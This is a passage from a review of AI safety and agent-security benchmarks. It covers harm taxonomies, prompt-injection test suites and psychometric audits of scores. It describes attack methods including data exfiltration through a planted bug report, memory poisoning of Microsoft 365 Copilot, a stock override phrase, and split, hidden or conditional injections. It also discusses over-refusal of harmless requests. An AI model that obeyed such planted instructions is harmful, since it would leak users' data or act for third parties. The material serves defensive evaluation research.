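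AILuminate is in current use and belongs to a later generation than Anthropic's dataset and HarmBench. MLCommons added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons now lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, still with 12 hazards, and says in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that it has benchmarked 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses AILuminate to describe the state of the field, reporting that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use and that all the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

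The older work still has influence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench's two schemes and singles out its contextual requests as particularly important. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. This reuse can easily carry gaps in old datasets into new ones.

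### AIR-Bench compiles laws and policies

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) wanted the categories in *AIR-BENCH 2024* to match the risks that governments and companies had written down. The benchmark uses a taxonomy called AIR 2024, whose compilers extracted risks by hand from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

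Language models drafted requests for each of the 314 categories, and people revised them. The researchers then added versions in uncommon dialects or with an appeal to authority, bringing the total to 5,694 requests. Each category has about 18, most of them variations on about six originals, so the result for any one category is rough.

GPT-4o judged the responses using separate instructions for each category. Of the 22 models tested, Claude 3 Sonnet refused most often (89% of requests) and DBRX Instruct least often (15%).

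Because the list was based on laws, it included harms that AI companies' policies and researchers' intuitions had missed. But lawmakers mostly write rules about harms that people have already noticed. None of the list's 45 third-level categories is named for flattery, a fault that OpenAI's evaluations missed in 2025.

A benchmark with a fixed list of categories also needs regular updates because the laws and policies behind it change. In a shorter version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues point out that many of the government rules had yet to take full effect and that companies regularly revise their policies. One of their sources was the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

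### How much of the AIR list did older benchmarks cover?

Zeng and colleagues also checked three older benchmarks against the 45 third-level categories. HEx-PHI covered 23 of them (51%) and HarmBench covered 12 (27%). SALAD-Bench, which merges eight public datasets, including Anthropic's red-teaming data, covered 32 (71%). For 21 of the categories, at most one benchmark had any coverage.

At least eight categories were missing from all three, including automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices, deterring people from taking part in democracy, and two categories on discrimination.

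An obvious objection is that Zeng and colleagues measured other people's benchmarks against a list that some of them had helped to compile, then offered a benchmark built on the same list. AIR-Bench covers 100% of the categories by construction. The percentages also depend on how the compilers divided harms into categories. Sexual content involving adults takes up four of the 45 (adult content, erotic content, non-consensual nudity and monetised content), while automated decision-making takes up only one. Omitting those four would therefore reduce a benchmark's coverage four times as much as omitting automated decisions about loans, jobs and housing.

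Zeng and colleagues can reasonably reply that they took their list of risks from public documents, including policies from three of the four companies whose rules Mazeika and colleagues used for HarmBench. Some gaps would also remain under almost any redrawing of the categories. Automated decision-making appears in the rules of all three jurisdictions, but none of the three benchmarks tests it.

That answer explains the missing categories better than the percentages. HarmBench's figure is low partly because Mazeika and colleagues had a different aim and wanted requests that almost nobody should have answered. Some gaps also may not be defects. "Disrupting social order" and "sowing division" are missing from all three benchmarks too, but those labels could cover legitimate protest, depending on who applies them.

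The mapping involves judgement. Discrimination was one of the most common tags in Anthropic's data, which is part of SALAD-Bench, yet the audit found that SALAD-Bench had no coverage of discrimination. Perhaps the crowdworkers were mostly trying to get the model to make offensive remarks about groups, while the AIR categories are about treating people unequally. A different auditor might have counted SALAD-Bench as covering discrimination.

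### One loan application, four schemes

One AIR-Bench example is mild enough to classify under every scheme. A user tells the model it is an assistant at a bank, gives it a customer's credit score, income and debts, and asks it to decide whether to approve a $50,000 loan. Suppose the model approves the loan and adds that a qualified person should check the decision.

| Scheme | Where the request would probably go | How the response would probably fare |
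|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Automated decision-making, under financing eligibility | Fail |
| AILuminate | Specialised advice (financial) | Pass, because of the disclaimer |
| HarmBench | Contextual by form, but no good match by subject | No result, because the filter for ambiguous requests would remove it |
| Anthropic's 2022 tags | "Other" | Depends on how harmful the crowdworker found it |

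The first result is less certain than it looks. Under AIR-Bench's general scoring rule, a model gets no credit for helping with a risky activity, even if it adds an ethical disclaimer. But Zeng and colleagues describe the prompts on automated decisions as a check on whether models add adequate disclaimers, and criticise most models for deciding on loans without any caution. The instructions for this category may therefore be more lenient than the general rule.

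If the user also asks the model to consider the customer's ethnicity, the request could now count as discrimination in the AIR taxonomy, and one of Anthropic's reviewers would probably choose "discrimination and injustice". AILuminate's hate category covers responses that demean or dehumanise people, which a courteous rejection letter doesn't do. A developer could therefore truthfully report good AILuminate results on hate even if its model rejected loan applicants because of their ethnicity.

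### Harms that don't translate

All four schemes started in English, as did most others. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 datasets (78%) were exclusively in English. To address this, many researchers have translated the requests. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and found that automatic translation often introduces errors and irrelevant cultural references. Translation also leaves the original list of harms in place.

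Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, scored 27 safety benchmarks from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The benchmarks averaged 0.81 for using locally derived harm categories and 0.44 for covering dialects and language mixing. Eighteen scored zero on the latter. One author did the original scoring, and a second rescored a sample. Their agreement was moderate overall and highest for local harm categories.

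One gap is that a benchmark tests a harm in only some of the languages people might use to ask about it. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of WildGuard, a safety classifier, on languages used in Singapore. It scored 79% for Singlish, an English-based creole, and 2% for Tamil, where 100% means perfect detection of harmful content. In another study they cite, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese.

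In one benchmark, however, Claude was less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as harmful.

The other gap arises when a harm is missing from the list in every language. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, identifies seven local categories absent from the MLCommons taxonomy, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misinterpretations of Pancasila, the country's national philosophy. PolyGuard applies the MLCommons taxonomy to 17 languages without checking whether it suits the cultures concerned. Translation can also lead to categories being removed. SafetyBench dropped its whole category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed too much.

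It is harder to say how much local categories affect a score. Mustafa and Wu point to FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes values such as harmony and benevolence. Its attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese-language benchmarks. But the prompts in FLAMES are also more adversarial, which may explain some of the gap, and perhaps most of it.

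Krasnodębska and colleagues found that studies use between one and 44 categories, often with inconsistent names, and they propose a common taxonomy. It includes local harms, but only as a single category for content that is sensitive in a particular culture or region. One failure rate covering Indonesian separatism, Bengali religious customs and all other such content would be nearly impossible to interpret.

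Local categories also raise the question of who gets to define harm. A model that refuses to discuss separatism may be avoiding incitement or suppressing ordinary political argument. A benchmark can distinguish the two only if it also includes harmless requests on the same subject and counts wrongful refusals. Mustafa and Wu found that five of the 27 safety benchmarks did this systematically.

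## Which attacks do agent-security benchmarks leave untested?

Agent-security benchmarks mostly test indirect prompt injection, where the user is honest and the attacker is a third party, whereas red-teaming datasets mostly test what a model does for a malicious user. The agent benchmarks usually pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and measure whether the agent follows a planted instruction it comes across while working on the task.

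### Four benchmarks, sorted four ways

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. It sorts the instructions by the attacker's goal. Thirty are meant to harm the user directly, for instance by moving money or unlocking a front door, and 32 are meant to steal private data. Each test begins after the agent has fetched the text containing the attacker's instruction, so it covers only the next step or two. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the tool the attacker wants and, for data theft, also sends the data on. Attacks on an agent based on GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when the instruction came with a stock phrase telling the agent to ignore everything before it.

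*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on complete tasks in four simulated applications: an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same application, which gives 629 cases from 97 tasks and 27 goals. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. A language model acting as judge might itself follow the planted instruction. Results vary a great deal by application. Against GPT-4o, attacks in Slack succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers there control much of what the agent reads.

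*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the stage of the agent's work that they target. The attacker may tamper with the user's prompt, a tool's response, the agent's memory, or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Across 13 models, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 28% for tool responses and 8% for memory. The benchmark lets the attacker add tools to the agent's toolkit, and it counts an attack as successful when the agent uses those tools. An attacker who only changed the amount in a routine payment would need no extra tool, so the benchmark wouldn't count the theft as a successful attack.

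*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much less power. Its agents browse working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the attacker can only post there as an ordinary user. The paper sorts 21 attacker goals by type of security violation, such as gaining access, destroying data or harassing people. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 started to follow the planted instruction in 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited abilities, so the lower figure could rise as agents improve, even if they become no easier to divert.

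### The same sentence can be an attack or a request

Classifying attacks by goal, task and stage misses many differences between planted instructions. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks and defences wrongly treat prompt injection as a single kind of attack. They sort attacks by nine properties and classify each planted instruction together with the user's task and the system's rules.

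Identifying an attack requires knowing the user's task, because the same words can be harmless or hostile. For example, a document might contain a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report is obeying a stranger if the user asked for a summary, but doing its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

The system's trust rules matter for a similar reason. An email asking for details of a planned share offering may be a normal request from a colleague or an attack by an outsider, and many systems treat the two senders differently. A defence that limits what emails from outsiders can make the system do won't stop an attacker inside the company, or one who has taken over a colleague's account.

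*AgentDyn*, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to test defences, includes helpful third-party instructions alongside the attacks, so an agent can't be both safe and useful by ignoring every instruction it reads.

Chang and colleagues include a property in their taxonomy only if it captures something the other properties don't fully express, and if changing it makes a real difference to whether an existing defence works, what the defence has to observe, where it has to intervene, or which assumptions it relies on. Nine properties met both criteria, and each has two categories.

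| Property | First category | Second category | Why a defender needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system doesn't trust the source | The system trusts the source | Limits on untrusted material don't apply to trusted sources |
| Fragmentation | The attack is in one piece | The attack is in several pieces | A filter that checks each input separately may find every piece harmless |
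| Presentation visibility | The user can see the text | The user can't see the text | A human reviewer can't object to text that the screen doesn't show |
| Instruction interpretability | A reviewer can read it directly | It needs decoding or translation | The agent may understand a language or code that the filter doesn't |
| Conditionality | It applies at once | It applies only if some condition is met | A trial run may not meet the condition |
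| Agent state modification | It leaves no lasting change in the agent | It changes the agent's memory, preferences or settings | Deleting the original text doesn't delete a rule the agent has stored |
| Topic relation | It has nothing to do with the user's task | It concerns the user's task | A filter may confuse the attack with legitimate content |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes | It changes only their content, such as the payee | A check on the list of actions won't reveal a new payee |
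| Original-task completion | It disrupts the user's task | It leaves the user's task intact | A correct result doesn't rule out a harmful side effect |

An attack can also combine these properties. An otherwise accurate summary that ends with a false support address completes the user's task and involves no unauthorised action, so it would pass both a check for task completion and a check for unauthorised actions.

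The labels describe what the attacker intended, not what the agent did. If they were based on the agent's behavior, an attack meant to leave the user's task alone would look disruptive when a weak agent failed at the task. Some labels still depend on judgement. Chang and colleagues treat booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics, but a researcher who counted both as travel would label more attacks as related to the user's task.

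Chang and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. They suggest that agents which handle images and sound may need a property for the medium, and that groups of agents may need one for attacks that spread between agents.

### Three real attacks with one name

Chang and colleagues tried out the taxonomy by classifying six attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products. All six are indirect prompt injections, but a defence that stops one can easily miss another.

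In the first case, an attacker posted what looked like an ordinary bug report in a public code repository. When a user asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent did so but also copied information from the user's private repositories into a public one. The attack was related to the user's task and didn't stop the agent from completing it, so a filter for irrelevant requests might well have missed the attack. A rule against moving private data to public places after reading untrusted text would have been a better defence.

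To stop the second attack, that rule would have to cover more than the agent's tools. The attack targeted an application that runs in the Mac's text terminal. The attacker planted an instruction in a spreadsheet. When the user asked about one customer, the model wrote a reply with other customers' data encoded in it, and part of that reply caused the terminal program to contact an outside server. Because the model hadn't chosen any tool, a developer would have to clean the model's output before the terminal displayed it.

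The third attack, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document at the user's request, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused it to store a malicious instruction in its memory, which affected later conversations. Restricting untrusted documents isn't enough to prevent this, because the agent can later retrieve the instruction from its own memory without opening the document again. The developer also has to control what the agent may write to memory and how it uses those memories.

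An agent could resist every attack of the first kind and have no protection against the third. Its overall attack success rate for "prompt injection" would be 0% on a benchmark that contained only the first kind.

### Nine benchmarks miss 19 of 144 combinations

Chang and colleagues then labelled nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP but not InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench. Most of the attacks in these benchmarks are visible, readable, unconditional and in one piece, and make no lasting change to the agent. Attacks with the opposite properties come mainly from benchmarks that researchers built to study them. *Trojan Hippo*, for example, covers instructions that stay inactive in an agent's memory until the user raises a certain subject, and *StepJack* covers attacks split into several pieces.

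Together, the nine benchmarks cover the individual categories fairly well, but they miss 19 of the 144 possible combinations of two properties (13.2%). The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations. For example, an attack can be hidden or visible, and either kind can be conditional or unconditional.

The gaps are concentrated in the 36 combinations, out of 144, whose two properties both come from the second category column of the table. The benchmarks miss 15 of these 36 combinations (41.7%) but only four of the other 108. The properties in that column are mostly less common in benchmarks, because they take more work to build into a test or require an agent with extra features, such as a memory.

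Even the 13.2% is favourable for most developers, since it assumes they run all nine benchmarks. Some of the labels are also incomplete. AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources its agents should trust, so Chang and colleagues marked that property as unknown. Of the nine benchmarks, only *DualView* focuses explicitly on that property.

### Why a large benchmark can be narrow

AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attacker goals, so a few new goals can add many test cases. The first version of its office suite had 40 user tasks and six attacker goals, which made 240 cases. The version that Chang and colleagues labelled has the same 40 tasks but 14 goals, which makes 560 cases. The eight new goals added 320 cases and raised the total across the four applications from 629 to 949. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also describes AgentDojo as having more than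 900 combinations. The extra cases are useful because an agent may resist a goal during one task and follow it during another. But pairing an old goal with another task doesn't add attacks that are split into pieces or that last beyond the session.

A benchmark that varies three of the nine properties and keeps the other six fixed can test at most 63 of the 144 combinations, however many cases it has. The 15 pairs of fixed properties contribute one combination each, the 18 pairs of one fixed and one varying property contribute two each, and the three pairs of varying properties contribute four each.

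The largest of the nine benchmarks, *LLMail-Inject*, has 208,095 different attacks from a public competition. All of them target an email assistant in one of four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks, so their labels may understate the variety of attacks, because competitors could disguise or reword their instructions.

Covering every pair is also an easy standard to meet. The nine properties allow 2⁹ = 512 complete descriptions of an attack, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each, but six well-chosen examples would cover all 144 pairwise combinations. A single attack with all nine properties from the second category column would fill all 15 gaps there. One test case would tell a developer very little, so a missing combination is more informative than a covered one.

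The count also doesn't measure how often attackers use each combination, and some of the missing ones may be rare. But the less common properties can matter. When Chang and colleagues altered 40 AgentDojo cases to include three of them, some attacks succeeded against an agent that had resisted all the originals.

### A grid of 24 cells

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks on language models much more broadly. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to find every attack named in 932 research papers, and produced a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 77 methods for generating attacks. They added 106 of the 507 types, which none of the papers mentioned, from the security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

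All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company. The papers come from the *LLM Security Database* run by Promptfoo, which also sells AI security products. Both companies stand to gain if customers think that public tests have large gaps, so readers have reason to check the count. They can do so because Iyer and colleagues list the methods they credited to each benchmark.

It is harder to judge how well the database represents the field. Promptfoo says people review and approve each paper before it appears there, but Iyer and colleagues found no formal criteria for inclusion. Of the 26 relevant attack papers they took from an independent survey, only eight were in the database. However, the taxonomy already included the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the database had cited them.

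Iyer and colleagues placed the 507 attack types in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's aims, and its six columns are techniques, defined by the defence each gets past. For instance, planted instructions exploit a model's failure to distinguish its user's instructions from outside data. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell and the benchmarks that test it.

| Aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion and deception | Disguised text | Images, audio and video | Planted instructions | Model internals |
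|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78; HarmBench (partly) | 108; HarmBench | 125; HarmBench | 53; HarmBench (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45; InjecAgent, AgentDojo | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0; InjecAgent, AgentDojo | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers, so the three benchmarks together cover at most six cells, or 25%. The overlap between InjecAgent and AgentDojo contradicts Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. Three other jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

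The grid lists no known attack types that steal information through planted instructions, yet two benchmarks test for such attacks, and InjecAgent has 32 such instructions. Iyer and colleagues probably classified these attacks as hijacking when they counted attack types, but as stealing information when they mapped the benchmarks.

### Is coverage 25% or 80%?

Iyer and colleagues give a second figure for the same benchmarks, about 80%. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or 81%.

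The two figures differ because the 25% gives equal weight to every cell, while the 80% gives equal weight to every attack type. Nearly three-quarters of the attack types target harmful output, the subject researchers have studied most and the one HarmBench tests.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure. They argue that the number of types in a cell reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it, and that a company facing attacks on its computing budget gains nothing from tests of harmful output. This is a good argument against the 80% figure, but it doesn't justify weighting cells equally. The cell for disrupting a service with disguised text contains one known attack type, but it counts as much as the cell for getting harmful output with disguised text, which contains 125. Neither figure accounts for how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does.

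The 80% is also generous because an attack type counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in the same cell. HarmBench's 18 attack methods are spread over four cells that contain 364 types. If its two partly covered cells didn't count, coverage would fall from 25% to 17% of cells and from 81% to 55% of types.

As with the AIR list of harms, the percentage of cells covered depends on how the researchers divided the categories. Splitting a row or column can raise it, although Iyer and colleagues say that splitting could only lower it. For example, if they divided harmful output into two kinds, and HarmBench tested both with all four techniques, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%.

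The size of the gap also depends on which benchmarks are audited. Agent Security Bench, which isn't in the audit, includes attacks that hijack an agent's tools through the user's prompt, and would probably fill at least one more cell. The gap Iyer and colleagues found is better understood as an upper bound, because extra tests can only make it smaller. They describe it as a lower bound on the gap in public testing because private tests may cover more, but more coverage would also make the gap smaller.

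A cell can count as covered even when many of the attacks in it are untested. Nearly all of the 512 kinds of attack that Chang and colleagues describe would go in a single column, the one for planted instructions. AgentDojo gets full credit for two cells in that column, even though tests of hidden, conditional and memory attacks come mainly from other benchmarks.

### One attack with 29 names

Counting attack types is difficult partly because researchers don't agree on what to call them. GCG, an automated method that searches for text strings to get past a model's refusals, appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. If each name were counted as a separate attack, a benchmark that tested only GCG could seem to cover 29 attacks. Another method, AutoDAN, has 11 names in 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues merged different names for the same attack and removed other duplicates, which reduced 6,366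 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks.

The opposite problem is an attack type that is too broad. Sixty of the 507 types each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for images altered to mislead a model, contains 126. A benchmark designer could test one of these techniques and claim to have covered the type, leaving the other 125 untested. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting the six worst types. This would change the share of types that the benchmarks cover but would hardly affect the 25%, because all six are in the row for harmful output.

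Cells are also easier to agree on than types. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same cell 86% of the time and the same type 70% of the time. Most of their disagreements about types were about how specific the label should be.

### Attacks that only waste time and money

None of the six audited benchmarks has a test designed for service disruption, the bottom row of the grid. Iyer and colleagues describe published attacks that make a model do far more work than a question needs. One made models write up to 46 times more text while reasoning, though their answers stayed correct. Another made a service respond 100 times more slowly, and five requests a minute were enough to cut its capacity to 1% of normal.

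A benchmark that checks only for harmful content would pass a model subjected to the first of these attacks, because the model's answer is harmless and correct. To detect the attack, testers would have to record how much text the model produces, how long it takes and what it costs. Adding such attacks to an existing benchmark wouldn't help unless its designers also changed the scoring.

AgentDojo is a partial exception because it reports how often agents still complete the user's task during an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest reading this as a kind of resistance to denial of service. For most models, the completion rate fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. But the attackers in those tests had other goals, such as stealing data, and the lost work was a side effect. The measure also ignores cost, so an agent that finished every task at 46 times the usual cost would get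 a perfect score on it.

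## Do the categories match the ways models differ?

Comparing a benchmark with a longer list of attacks shows what the benchmark leaves untested, but not whether its categories correspond to real differences between models. If fraud and harassment deserve separate categories, some models should be good at refusing one and poor at refusing the other. If each model refuses both about equally well, the second score adds almost nothing to the first.

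Researchers have begun to test whether benchmark categories match the ways models differ, using methods from psychometrics, which measures traits such as ability or personality. The results so far suggest that models differ in more than one way, but that the usual lists of harms capture those differences only roughly.

### What a score has to measure

In psychometrics, a construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) uses a strict definition of construct validity, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury.

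Many averages don't measure a single attribute. Averaging a pupil's spelling mark and sprint time, for example, gives a number that doesn't correspond to any one ability. The same may be true of a safety score. It can still be a useful summary, but a buyer can't conclude from it that one model is better than another at any particular thing.

### How item response theory finds hidden dimensions

Item response theory starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each test item, and a pass or fail in each cell. On a benchmark of harmful requests, a pass usually means that the model refused. The theory gives each model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of a pass is

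P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. Software estimates all of these numbers together by looking for values that fit the table well.

To the software, "ability" is just a position on a line, with no meaning specified in advance. A single line works if models differ mainly in how much they have of one thing. In that case, a model that refuses the hard requests will nearly always refuse the easy ones. But suppose one model refuses to help with fraud and readily reproduces song lyrics, while another does the opposite. No ranking of the items by difficulty can explain both models, so the equation needs a second ability, which the software finds as a second dimension.

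Extra dimensions nearly always improve the equation's fit to the data used to estimate it. Researchers therefore hide some of the cells, fit the equation to the rest and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. The usual measure is log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the equation gave to the actual outcomes in the hidden cells. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

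### HarmBench needs more than one score

*HELM Safety*, a public leaderboard launched at Stanford in 2024 by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, combines five existing benchmarks. Two language models judge the responses on four of them, and the fifth is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A model's overall score is the average of its five benchmark scores. At the launch, Kaiyom and colleagues warned that the best models' high scores were a sign of saturation.

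Stewart and colleagues audited the version current in June 2026, using the 81 models with complete data. They asked whether the four judged benchmarks measure a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They couldn't tell for Anthropic's red-teaming data, SimpleSafetyTests or the harmful part of XSTest, because these three benchmarks are saturated and can't show how the models differ. Average pass rates on them were between 92% and 94%, even though a response passed only if both judges gave it full marks.

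That left HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67% and 398 usable items. HarmBench sorts its requests both by subject and by form, so Stewart and colleagues could compare the two schemes. In each of five random splits, they hid a fifth of the responses. The last column of the table gives each log-loss as the typical probability (a geometric mean) assigned to what the model actually did.

| Explanation of the results | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
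|---|---|---|
| Every response has a 67% chance of passing | 0.63 | 53% |
| One dimension (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, with no categories supplied | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, by form of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, by subject of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

One dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, which gives some support to the idea that some models are generally more inclined to refuse. But three dimensions did better in all five splits. The three are plain requests, requests with a passage of context, and requests for copyrighted text.

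Separating HarmBench's seven subjects predicts responses better than using one overall score. But it does hardly better than separating the three forms, and the difference of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between random splits. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three forms because the forms explain the results about as well with fewer estimated quantities.

Apart from copyright, models' abilities on different subjects are also correlated, mostly at about 0.65 to 0.85. The seven category scores therefore provide much less information than seven independent scores would.

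Copyright is the outlier in both schemes, and its correlations with the other subjects range from 0.34 to 0.64. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with how readily it refuses. Stewart and colleagues repeated the comparison without the copyright items to see whether they explained the whole result. Separating plain from contextual requests still helped in all five new splits, but only slightly, with log-loss falling from 0.293 to 0.278.

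In a separate check, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, two models with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever made them, but on 13 items they weren't. When the researchers matched the models separately on plain, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still differed. The simplest explanation is that a single score had mixed different strengths. However, they matched the models using the same items they were testing, so the matching may also have hidden some real differences between the companies.

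The audit covers HarmBench's requests without jailbreaks, so it can't show whether resistance to attack techniques is a separate dimension. An earlier comparison by Kaiyom and colleagues suggests that it might be. They gave nine models HarmBench requests with text strings found by GCG, the automated jailbreak method. Scores fell by 26% on average, but the drop was 10% for GPT-4o mini and 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

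### What 81 related models cannot settle

Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers, who are mostly independent of one another. The audit had fewer models than items, and many of the models are closely related. Some entries are the same model with different settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. Models from one company tend to share training methods, so the effects of that training could look like a general dimension of safety.

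There is good evidence that one dimension is too few for these models, but it doesn't establish how many are needed or prove that plain and contextual requests draw on two distinct attributes. The newest models in the pool date from late 2025, and later ones may differ in other ways. The software predicted the hidden responses using other responses from the same models and other models' responses to the same items, so its good predictions don't show that HarmBench can predict a model's response to an unfamiliar kind of request.

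Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for dimensions across eight benchmarks in a somewhat larger pool of 134 models. One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but say they can't clearly decide between two dimensions and three.

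Refusal strictness is the easiest to interpret. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). Scores on both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with scores on a benchmark that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise its model's scores on the first two benchmarks and lower its score on the third just by making the model refuse more.

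The other groups are odder. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, but it shares a group with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer, also a set of harmful requests, shares a group with a test of common misconceptions.

The three dimensions may partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks are scored, rather than different kinds of safety. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use language models as judges, both in the contextual-harm group use simple text matching, and both in the truthfulness group use smaller models trained for scoring.

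### The same responses under five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much scoring matters by changing the scorer while keeping the responses the same. It used five benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark supplied a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling a response unsafe. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked every answer, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

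The prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far apart the scorers can be:

| Scorer | Share of the same responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left ForbiddenQuestions out of their model comparison because its scores barely differ between models.

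Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. They treat each scorer as a single unit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge model from the effects of its instructions or threshold.

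The ranking of models was much steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination. Two of the three models altered to stop them refusing stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

This stability at the ends deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of unreliable benchmarks. A company that only wants to rule out a model without working safeguards could probably use any of the four scorers that distinguish between models. The choice of scorer becomes a problem when the company has to decide between two reasonably safe models, which is the more common decision.

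### Does "privacy" mean the same thing in two benchmarks?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also applied a test that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Suppose two benchmarks each have a fraud category. If both categories measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. The two fraud rankings should also agree more closely than the rankings for fraud and, say, malware within one benchmark. Otherwise a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm named in the category.

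The table gives the average correlations between rankings.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
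| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

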